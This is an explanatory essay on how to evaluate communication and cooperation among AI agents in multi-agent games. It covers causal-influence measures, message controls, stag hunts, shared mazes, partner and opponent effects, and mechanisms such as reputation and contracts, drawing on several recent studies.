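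In one experiment, pairs of agents learned through reinforcement learning to play single-round games, each with a new random payoff table. Before moving, each agent sent the other one symbol from a small set. In the smallest games, the link between an agent's message and its own next move measured 0.20, where 0 means no link. A reader of the transcripts would probably have concluded that the agents were announcing their plans.

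The researchers then trained new agents, but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. The messages could no longer help anyone, yet the link between an agent's message and its own move was still 0.20, and the average reward barely changed (1.42 compared with 1.43). The link existed because each agent used the same internal features to choose its message and its move. When separate networks made the two choices, the link fell to 0.03.

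Language models could also appear to communicate when their messages have no effect. In BattleAgentBench, one reply contains the agent's plan, its move and its message, so the message will usually match the move whether or not anyone reads it. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that agents in several studies settled on strategies that didn't use language, even when they seemed to be communicating.

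### Measuring influence

To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed the *causal influence of communication*. The evaluator holds the situation fixed, gives the receiver each possible message in turn, and records how its choice of action changes:

*influence = sum over all messages and actions of p(message) × p(action | message) × log₂ [p(action | message) ÷ p(action)]*

Here p(message) is how likely the sender is to send that message in this situation, p(action | message) is how likely the receiver is to take an action after reading it, and p(action) is how likely the receiver is to take that action overall.

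Suppose tank A can tell tank B to attack the left base or the right base, and is equally likely to send either message. B follows the message 80% of the time. Overall, B attacks each base half the time, so the influence is

0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits.

It would be 0 if B ignored A and 1 bit if B always obeyed.

The published figures use a different scale, on which no influence gives the minimum value, the natural logarithm of the number of possible messages. In the smallest games, the minimum was 1.386 and the agents averaged 1.408. The value was within 2% of the minimum in 89% of those games and in 99.9% of the largest ones, so the agents almost never responded to the messages.

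Holding the situation fixed matters because the match between messages and moves can overstate or understate the messages' influence. If both tanks can see that the left base is undefended, A may say "left" and B may go left without reading the message. Now suppose B joins A's attack when the two bases are far apart, but attacks the other base when they are close together. If both situations are equally common, B goes left after only half of A's "left" messages, so it appears to ignore them even though it uses every one.

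The measure also depends on how likely the sender was to send each message. If A says "left" 99% of the time in a given situation, the influence can't exceed 0.08 bits, even if B always obeys. It therefore helps to report the difference in B's behaviour after each message too. In the example, B attacks the left base 80% of the time after one message and 20% after the other, a difference of 60 percentage points. Language models can write too many different messages to test them all. Lowe and colleagues suggest testing a small sample of messages that the sender might have sent.

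High influence doesn't prove cooperation, because a rival that falls for a lie has listened too.

### Coordinating without talking

An evaluator also needs to know how well the same agents coordinate without exchanging messages. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* measured this in 2026 for two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and 11 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

In the two-player games, two copies of a model saw a payoff table with two to ten actions per player, and each stated how likely it was to choose each action. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a preference for the first option on the list wouldn't look like coordination. When a pair did at least as well as the equilibrium, its score was

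*score = (joint payoff − equilibrium payoff) ÷ (best joint payoff − equilibrium payoff)*

A score of 1 means the best possible result for the pair, and 0 means the equilibrium result. Results below the equilibrium are scored on a similar scale down to −1.

Suppose the players earn 3 and 2 points if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each earns 1.2 points on average. Two copies that both choose A earn 5 points together instead of 2.4, which gives them a score of 1.

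Gemini averaged 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. Many open-weight models also did well when the best result required both players to choose the same action, but several scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, when it required different actions. Two copies that reason alike tend to pick the same action, and neither has a reason to be the one to switch.

When a game has several symmetric equilibria, the formula uses the one with the lowest joint payoff as its baseline, so a positive score doesn't show that a pair reached a good equilibrium.

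Teams did much worse. To save money, the researchers tested only the open-weight models in games between two teams of two or three agents. With two actions, eight of the 11 models scored below the equilibrium in three of the six types of game, but every model beat it in the type where each team needs a set number of members to choose the same action. With three actions, nearly all the models fell below the equilibrium in nearly every type. These scores add the two teams' payoffs together, so they don't show how well one team would coordinate against another.

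An evaluator can subtract the rate at which agents coordinate without messages from the rate with them. If two tanks attack the same base in 60% of games without messages and 80% with them, the messages added 20 percentage points. If the evaluator instead assumed that tanks without messages choose between two bases at random, and so match half the time, they would attribute 30 points to the messages.

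The difference between scores with and without messages shows what the channel adds, but not how much the agents use it. Two tanks may rely on a shared habit when they can't talk and on messages when they can, and score the same either way. An unchanged score therefore doesn't prove that the agents ignored each other's messages.

### One word in a stag hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou tested messages in a stag hunt for four players over three rounds. If all four hunt stag, each earns 10 points. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters earn nothing and the hare hunters earn 3 points each. So hunting stag is worthwhile only if there is at least a 30% chance that the other three will all do the same. If they decide independently, each must be at least 67% likely to hunt stag, because 0.67³ is about 0.3.

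In one setup, each agent broadcast a single word before choosing. The version of the paper available in March 2026 reports that cooperation in groups of four different open-weight models from 2024 rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% with them. Another version of the paper gives 48.3% with messages.

The higher figure fits the payoffs better. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested groups of two pairs, each pair from one model family. With messages, these groups averaged 30 points per player, which is possible only if everyone hunted stag in every round. That is a cooperation rate of 100%, but a table in the version with the lower figure lists the rate as 50%. Each lower figure is half the corresponding higher one, perhaps because the analysis counted the choice of a word as a separate decision.

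The agents mostly used their word to name the action they wanted. "Stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well.

The word may not be the only cause of the cooperation, because the instructions changed along with the channel. The prompt for choosing a word told agents to send a message that would help them coordinate, and the next prompt asked whether the words they had received signalled an intent to cooperate. The version without messages instead asked them to consider the risk of coordination failure. If agents cooperated just as often when a program replaced their words with random ones, the instructions would be the more likely cause.

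Without messages, the groups made of same-family pairs cooperated 52.2% of the time. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that related models share habits that help them coordinate. But the printed prompt doesn't identify the other players, so it gives an agent no reason to start out more cooperative when a related model is in the group. The choice of models may matter more, because the hunt fails if even one player hunts hare. A single cautious model could therefore make every mixed group fail, while groups without that model succeed.

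Messages can also increase cooperation while making the players worse off. In another game, four agents contributed tokens to a shared pot and could then pay to punish each other. When they could send messages, contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Every contribution increased the group's total, so punishment must have caused the fall.

Madmoun and Lahlou also used this game, rather than the stag hunt, to check stronger OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. Contributions rose from 0% to 100% with messages. In that version, however, contributors got back every token they put in, so they lost nothing by cooperating unless someone punished them.

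### Changing what the channel carries

Researchers can also alter messages instead of removing them. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) ran a stag hunt in which agents chose in turn and could read each earlier player's choice and one-sentence justification. A program secretly reversed some agents' choices, changing both the report that later agents read and the action that counted in the game. It also had the same model write a new justification to match the reversed choice.

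In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, success fell from 97.2% when the program reversed one agent's choices to 12.3% when it reversed four agents'. The reversals themselves caused most of this fall. If all five agents choose stag and the program reverses three of them, only two stag hunters remain. When success was calculated from the agents' original choices, it fell only to 77.8%.

Even the original choices don't show whether agents believe false messages, because the reported actions were true. An agent that read "hare" learned what that player would really do, so hunting hare in response could be sensible. To test whether agents believe lies, the program would have to change the report without changing the action. Liu and colleagues left that test for future work.

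The agents seemed to respond to the messages. An agent that had read only "stag" reports was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than one that had read only "hare" reports. But this is a correlation, and all the agents in a group were copies of one model with much the same history, so some of them would have agreed even without the messages.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) let agents send only ten numbers at a time in *When Numbers Start Talking*. Pairs of agents running models from 2024 and 2025 played four simple games. For single-round games, the table shows how often the receiver's move was related to the numbers it had read. Each case is one combination of model, game, assigned personalities and number format.

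| Source of the numbers | Cases with a significant link |
|---|---|
| **Agent with instructions to send a message** | 21 of 60 |
| **Agent with instructions to write random numbers** | 23 of 57 |
| **Random number generator** | 0 of 53 |

Chance alone would produce about three significant links in each row. The receivers therefore seem to have reacted to numbers other agents had written, even when the sender had not been told to communicate.

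Some of the agents' numeric messages were easy to interpret. In one common exchange, a cooperative agent sent ten 3s and a selfish agent answered with ten 5s. In that game, each player earns 3 if both cooperate, and a player who exploits a cooperator earns 5.

The links could have another cause, because Buscemi and colleagues analysed the messages after the games and didn't change what the receiver read. The second agent saw the first agent's numbers before writing its own. If it copied them, its numbers would match the first agent's move even if the first agent never looked at the reply.

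Meaningless numbers also changed behaviour. In a prisoner's dilemma between two cooperative copies of Mistral Large, the agents cooperated 59% of the time when they received numbers from the random generator, compared with 95% in the other conditions. Their moves showed no significant link to which numbers they received, so cooperation seems to have dropped simply because numbers were present.

### Which part of the communication system helped?

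Developers often add messages along with several other features, such as a memory or a fixed message format. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested such features separately in a game where four to eight teammates collect resources and take them to warehouses. Each agent sees only the area around it, and there are no rivals. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| | No memory or messages | Memory only | Memory and messages |
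|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 18.6 | 50.1 | 60.1 |
| **Qwen-Plus** | 38.7 | 53.4 | 62.1 |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 42.6 | 50.7 | 60.7 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 23.9 | 25.8 | 30.4 |

For DeepSeek-V3.2, memory accounts for 31.5 points of the 41.5-point gain between the first and last columns. An evaluator who compared only those two columns could mistake the whole gain for better communication. Memory also helped Qwen-Plus more than messages did, while the other two models gained more from messages.

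Scores also depended on how agents chose when and to whom to write, and on the format of their messages. When Qwen-Plus agents wrote to randomly chosen teammates, they scored 53.2, no better than with memory alone. When they decided for themselves whether to write and to whom, they scored 59.8. A fixed format, with fields for the agent's state, observations and plans, raised the score to 62.1 and shortened the messages by 39% in total.

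An agent can act on a message without benefiting from it. In one game, an agent told a teammate about a warehouse that the teammate couldn't see. The teammate went there, confirmed that it had room and delivered four units of sand. In another game, an agent could see that the warehouse it was standing at had no room for sand, but according to an earlier message there was space. The agent tried to deliver anyway, "trusting the team's verified report over stale per-type display", and failed.

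### Five controls for one exchange

Suppose tank A tells its teammate B, "The left base is open. I'm attacking it, so join me." B attacks the left base and they destroy it together. B may have followed the message, noticed the same opening or been lucky. The table lists five ways to investigate which of these happened, from weakest to strongest.

| Control | What B receives | What it helps to rule out |
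|---|---|---|
| **No channel** | No message | Tacit coordination |
| **Irrelevant text** | An equally long passage about gardening | Effects of a longer prompt or of writing a message |
| **Shuffled messages** | A message that A wrote in another game | Effects of the message's topic or tone |
| **Edited message** | The same message with "right" instead of "left" | Differences between games |
| **Repeated replay** | Each version many times at the same moment | Luck |

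An evaluator can compare games with and without the message channel, but removing the channel also changes the agents' prompts, as it probably did in BattleAgentBench. If the tanks attack the same base in 80% of games with messages and 60% without, some of the 20-point difference may come from the change in prompts.

Lowe and colleagues warn that removing the channel may also make a neural network fail just because its input suddenly looks different, even if the missing messages contained nothing useful. They recommend training agents separately with and without a channel. Evaluators who use ready-made language models can't do that, but they can remove references to the missing messages from the prompt.

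**Irrelevant text.** A still writes its message, but the program delivers the gardening passage instead. If the tanks attack the same base in 65% of games, 5 of the 20 points don't depend on what B reads about the battle. Those points may arise because A plans more carefully when it has to explain its plan. The remaining 15 points are a better estimate of what the messages add, although strange text might disrupt B, as random numbers seem to have disrupted Mistral Large.

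A message about tanks may remind B that it has a teammate or should be attacking bases, regardless of its other content. To control for this, an evaluator can shuffle the messages, giving B one from another game that keeps the reminder but doesn't match A's current plan. The replacement should come from the same map and a similar point in the game, or B may notice that it makes no sense.

If B follows its messages 80% of the time and half of the shuffled ones name the wrong base, the tanks will attack the same base in only 50% of games. This drop from 80% is strong evidence that B acts on the messages. But the 30-point difference overstates how much the real messages help, because the wrong ones do harm. With irrelevant text, the tanks attacked the same base in 65% of games. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a similar control in their tests of Cicero.

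The evaluator can edit a message and check whether B behaves differently. The evaluator pauses the game after A has chosen its move and written its message, but before B reads the message. B then receives either the original or a copy with "right" in place of "left". The map, the history and A's move stay the same, so any consistent difference in B's behaviour must come from that one word. If A's move changed too, as it did in Liu and colleagues' program, the evaluator could not separate the message's effect on the result from the move's effect.

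**Repeated replay.** Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so B might respond differently to the same message. If B ignored A and picked a base by tossing a coin, it would still appear to obey both versions a quarter of the time. Running each version 100 times makes it possible to tell the message's effect from chance. If B attacks the left base 80 times after "left" and 20 times after "right", the difference is 60 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11.

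Replays also take little computation. Duffy and colleagues, who used them to study persuasion in *Diplomacy*, estimate that replaying one phase 30 to 120 times means processing about an eightieth as much text as playing the same number of full games. To find out whether B's response also helped the team, the evaluator can continue each replay to the end of the game and compare the scores.

Replaying a game from one moment a hundred times only measures whether the message mattered at that moment. If the evaluator picks the moment because its message looks impressive, the result will exaggerate how often messages matter. It is better to choose many moments at random before reading any messages.

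## How far does the result depend on the partners and opponents?

Changing the partners and opponents can reverse how models rank on cooperation. In a joint maze task, *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did better than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 when the partner was xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but worse when the partner was another Claude Sonnet 4. Cooperation takes at least two agents, so a model's score also reflects the other agents' behavior.

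### Three ways to fill the other seats

| Other seats | What the results can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies of the evaluated model** | How well a group of identical agents works | Whether the model can work with anyone else |
| **One reference model** | How models compare in the same company | Whether the ranking would hold in other company |
| **A pool of varied models** | How a model does on average in mixed company | Which partners help or hurt it, unless the evaluator reports them separately |

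A model's results can differ greatly depending on whether it plays against copies of itself or against other models. In *SocialGym* (2026), GPT-5 mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves in *Werewolf* against a pool of other models, but only 37% when the villagers were also GPT-5 mini. Google's Gemma 3 12B won 90% as the werewolves against its own copies. Gemma may play werewolves well or villagers badly, and games between copies can't distinguish the two.

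Copies of a model can also succeed together through a habit that no other model shares. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-player game in which only the first player can see whether an animal is a cat or a dog. The pair gains 10 points if the second player guesses correctly and loses 10 if the guess is wrong. The first player can signal without losing points by switching a light on or off, or give up 5 points to remove a wall and reveal the animal.

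"On means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, but the players can't agree on one beforehand. If a partner is equally likely to assume either, a signal followed by a guess is worth 0 points on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Gemini 3 Pro always switched the light on for a cat, so it did well with copies of itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini followed this rule, but GPT-5.2 treated "on" as the natural signal for a dog. With an added instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the agents consistently removed the wall.

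Mixing models doesn't always cause such failures. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams made up of a single model averaged 14.9 points in *Hanabi* with Grok 3 Mini and 11.3 with OpenAI's o4-mini. Teams of one Grok and one or more o4-minis scored in between. But this is only one pair of models, and the mixed teams in ALEM coordinated worse than the average of their members.

### Why a weak reference model is a problem

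In a test of dynamic cooperation, a fixed reference model is both the opponent and the only possible ally. For example, BattleAgentBench uses Yi-1.5-9B, and the *Diplomacy* games of Duffy and colleagues use Devstral Small.

Suppose one model makes a sensible offer in 90% of games and another does so in 50%. If the reference model follows through on 80% of sensible offers, the first model forms a working alliance with it in 72% of games and the second in 40%. If the reference model follows through on only 20%, these figures fall to 18% and 10%. The better negotiator then looks poor, and the gap between the models shrinks from 32 percentage points to 8. By the rule of thumb used earlier for BattleAgentBench, an evaluator would need about 300 games per model to detect the smaller gap and about 35 to detect the larger one.

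Weak opponents cause a different problem by making alliances unnecessary. A model with an 85% chance of winning alone can gain at most 15 percentage points from an ally, and the ally may betray it. Refusing every offer may be its best strategy, but an evaluator who counts alliances would record a failure to cooperate.

A weak reference model can also make cooperation look easier than it is. It may accept one-sided deals that a stronger player would refuse, or keep relying on agreements with a partner that has already broken one.

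### Good alone, worse in pairs

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, mostly from 2025, on mazes of 6 by 6 cells. Each of two agents received a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could write whatever they liked for up to 50 turns, but they had to agree on every move. Another model, GPT-4.1, read the conversation and extracted the route. The score gives credit for partial progress:

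*score = (length of shortest route − distance left to the goal) ÷ length of shortest route*

If the shortest route has eight steps and the pair stops two steps from the goal, it scores 0.75.

To measure maze-solving skill separately, the researchers also had each model solve the mazes alone, once with the full map and once with the two partial maps. About half the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with the partial ones. Almost all of them did worse again when two copies had to share the information. GPT-4.1 mini could solve mazes alone, but two copies scored 0.39 on average and reached the goal in only 1% of games. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88 and reached the goal in 66%.

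Some pairs failed because they never agreed on how to describe the maze. This happened even between copies of the same model. In one game, one copy of Grok 3 gave the row first and the other gave the column first, so they disagreed about where the walls were.

Part of the drop may have other causes. An agent working alone could write out a whole route and review it, while a pair had to agree on each move in turn. If each agreed move is right 95% of the time, all eight moves in a route will be right only 66% of the time.

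The order of speaking also mattered in mixed pairs. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In the examples Davidson and colleagues printed, o3 opened by listing its map with clear coordinates, which GPT-4.1 mini then adopted. When GPT-4.1 mini opened by suggesting a move to the right, o3 copied its approach and planned one step at a time. An opening message from o3 also helped when another copy of GPT-4.1 mini replaced o3 immediately after that message.

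The table shows the reversal between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Each score for a mixed pair averages the results for the two speaking orders.

| | With Grok 3 Mini | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With GPT-4.1 | With Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

An evaluator who tested each model only with copies of itself would rank GPT-4.1 first (0.55 compared with 0.48 for Claude), although Claude did better with every other partner. Two copies of Claude sometimes got stuck asking each other to confirm the last move. They also sometimes split up to explore separately, which the grading program couldn't handle, so some of Claude's low score is due to measurement error.

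A mixed pair can also score lower than either model does with copies of itself. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.39 and 0.36 with their own copies, but 0.28 or 0.32 together, depending on which spoke first.

### When the partner keeps changing

The maze pairs shared a goal. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, studied players with conflicting interests, and ran every combination of six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. They used four social dilemmas:

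- the prisoner's dilemma
- the traveller's dilemma, where two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 and the cheaper one takes business from the other
- a trust game, where one player decides whether to invest more money and the other decides whether to share the returns
- a public goods game, where three players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally

The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points, then compared four ways of making cooperation worthwhile. With *repetition*, the same players keep meeting and see what happened in the last three rounds. With *reputation*, each player gets new partners every round and sees their recent record. An extended version of reputation also shows the records of those partners' earlier partners.

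The other two methods involve binding arrangements. With *mediation*, players can let a mediator choose their actions according to a plan that everyone knows in advance. With *contracts*, they can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use, but they couldn't otherwise exchange messages.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

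| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.801 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.695 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.587 |
| **Reputation** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.321 |
| **Extended reputation** | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.072 |

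Tewolde and colleagues concluded that cooperation based on repetition declines sharply when partners change. The average fell from 0.587 with fixed partners to 0.321 with changing partners, and to 0.227 with the longer records. In the traveller's dilemma, cooperation almost disappeared.

The agents also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet.

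The comparison changes both whom the agents meet and what they have to read. Under repetition, an agent reads about its own dealings with its partner, while under reputation it has to interpret a stranger's dealings with other strangers. Some of the drop may therefore come from difficulty using the records. Tewolde also cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the ranking applies to these particular versions of the mechanisms, and that reputation might work better if agents could agree on how to judge a record.

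The mix of models mattered as much as the mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. With repetition, the average rose from 0.587 to 0.992, though only the models' shares of the population changed. In one public goods example with contracts, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B ranked second of the six models when all were equally common but fifth by the end, so a model's rank holds only for the pool in which it was measured.

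### What agents believe about their partners

An agent's behaviour can also depend on who it thinks its partner is. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told agents how similar, as a percentage, their partner's decision-making was to their own. The agents then played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without messages. Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the cooperator earned nothing.

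Without any mention of similarity, eight of the nine models almost always defected. When told about similarity, six of those eight never cooperated at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of cases, but never at 100%. The ninth model, GPT-4o, chose more or less at random throughout.

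Some agents treated the percentage as the chance *b* that the partner would make the same choice. If the partner defects the rest of the time, cooperating scores 2*b* points on average and defecting scores 1, so cooperating is better when *b* is above 50%. If the partner instead makes the opposite choice the rest of the time, defecting scores *b* + 3(1 − *b*), so cooperating is better only when *b* is above 75%. The agents used both assumptions in their reasoning, but the first was more common.

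Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because an agent's choice is evidence of what a similar partner will choose, but not under causal decision theory, because choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the partner to cooperate. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason in the causal way, which explains why it defected even at 100%.

Where the percentage came from made little difference to the agents' choices. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to it when told it was based on random coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. The effect was weaker with three players. In a public goods game, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B never cooperated more than 42% of the time, whatever the percentage.

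Telling agents that they face a copy of themselves may produce cooperation that would disappear with a different partner. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* gave its agents this information. Even without being told, an agent might guess that it faces a copy from its partner's writing style, although Kundu and colleagues didn't test this.

Believing that the partner is a copy can also make coordination worse. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that it was playing with an identical model, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. Instead, it switched the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. The effect may differ between the two games because two copies do well in the prisoner's dilemma if they both cooperate, but in the animal game they have different roles and need a shared code.

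To separate the effect of the partner from the effect of the belief, an evaluator can vary both:

| | Agent is told that its partner is a copy | Agent is told nothing about its partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner is a copy** | Both effects | Effect of the partner |
| **Partner is another model** | Effect of the belief | Baseline |

The prompts should otherwise be identical, and the player names shouldn't reveal the models.

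### A partner-by-partner table

An evaluator who pairs every model with every other gets a table of scores instead of a single score. Suppose models A, B and C play a tank battle with four separate sides. In each game, two of these models, or two copies of one, play two of the sides, and the same reference model always plays the other two. The table shows invented average scores for the model in each row.

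| | With A | With B | With C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9 | 5 | 2 | 5.3 |
| **B** | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| **C** | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4.7 |

The ranking is A, B, C when A is in the other seat and C, B, A when C is. Each model comes first when paired with a copy of itself, so an evaluator could make any of the three win by choosing the reference model. If the evaluator paired each model only with a copy of itself, B would come last with 6 points, although it has the highest average.

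The average also depends on which models are in the pool. If the evaluator adds a fourth model that behaves exactly like C, A's average falls to 4.5 and C's rises to 5.3. C moves from last place to ahead of A without playing any better. To avoid this problem, Tewolde and colleagues also ranked their models with a method called deviation ratings, which ignores duplicates.

The table can also show whether two models are a particularly bad match. The overall average is 5.2. A scores 0.1 above it, and models that play with C score 0.6 below it, so A should score about 4.8 with C. It scores only 2. The difference of nearly 3 points comes from the combination and would not show up in either model's average.

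Each pair should also play from every seat, since starting positions and speaking order can change the result. Two different models can occupy the four seats in 12 ways, and two copies of one model can do so in six. Playing each arrangement once for all three models takes 54 games and gives 12 scores per cell. Playing each arrangement eight times would take 432 games and give 96 scores per cell, enough to detect a difference of about one point if scores vary as little as the more optimistic estimate for BattleAgentBench suggests.

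In a game with dynamic cooperation, A and B can share a battle without forming an alliance, since A may join one of the reference tanks or fight alone. The evaluator should therefore publish a second table of the same shape that records how often each pair formed an alliance and which side broke it.
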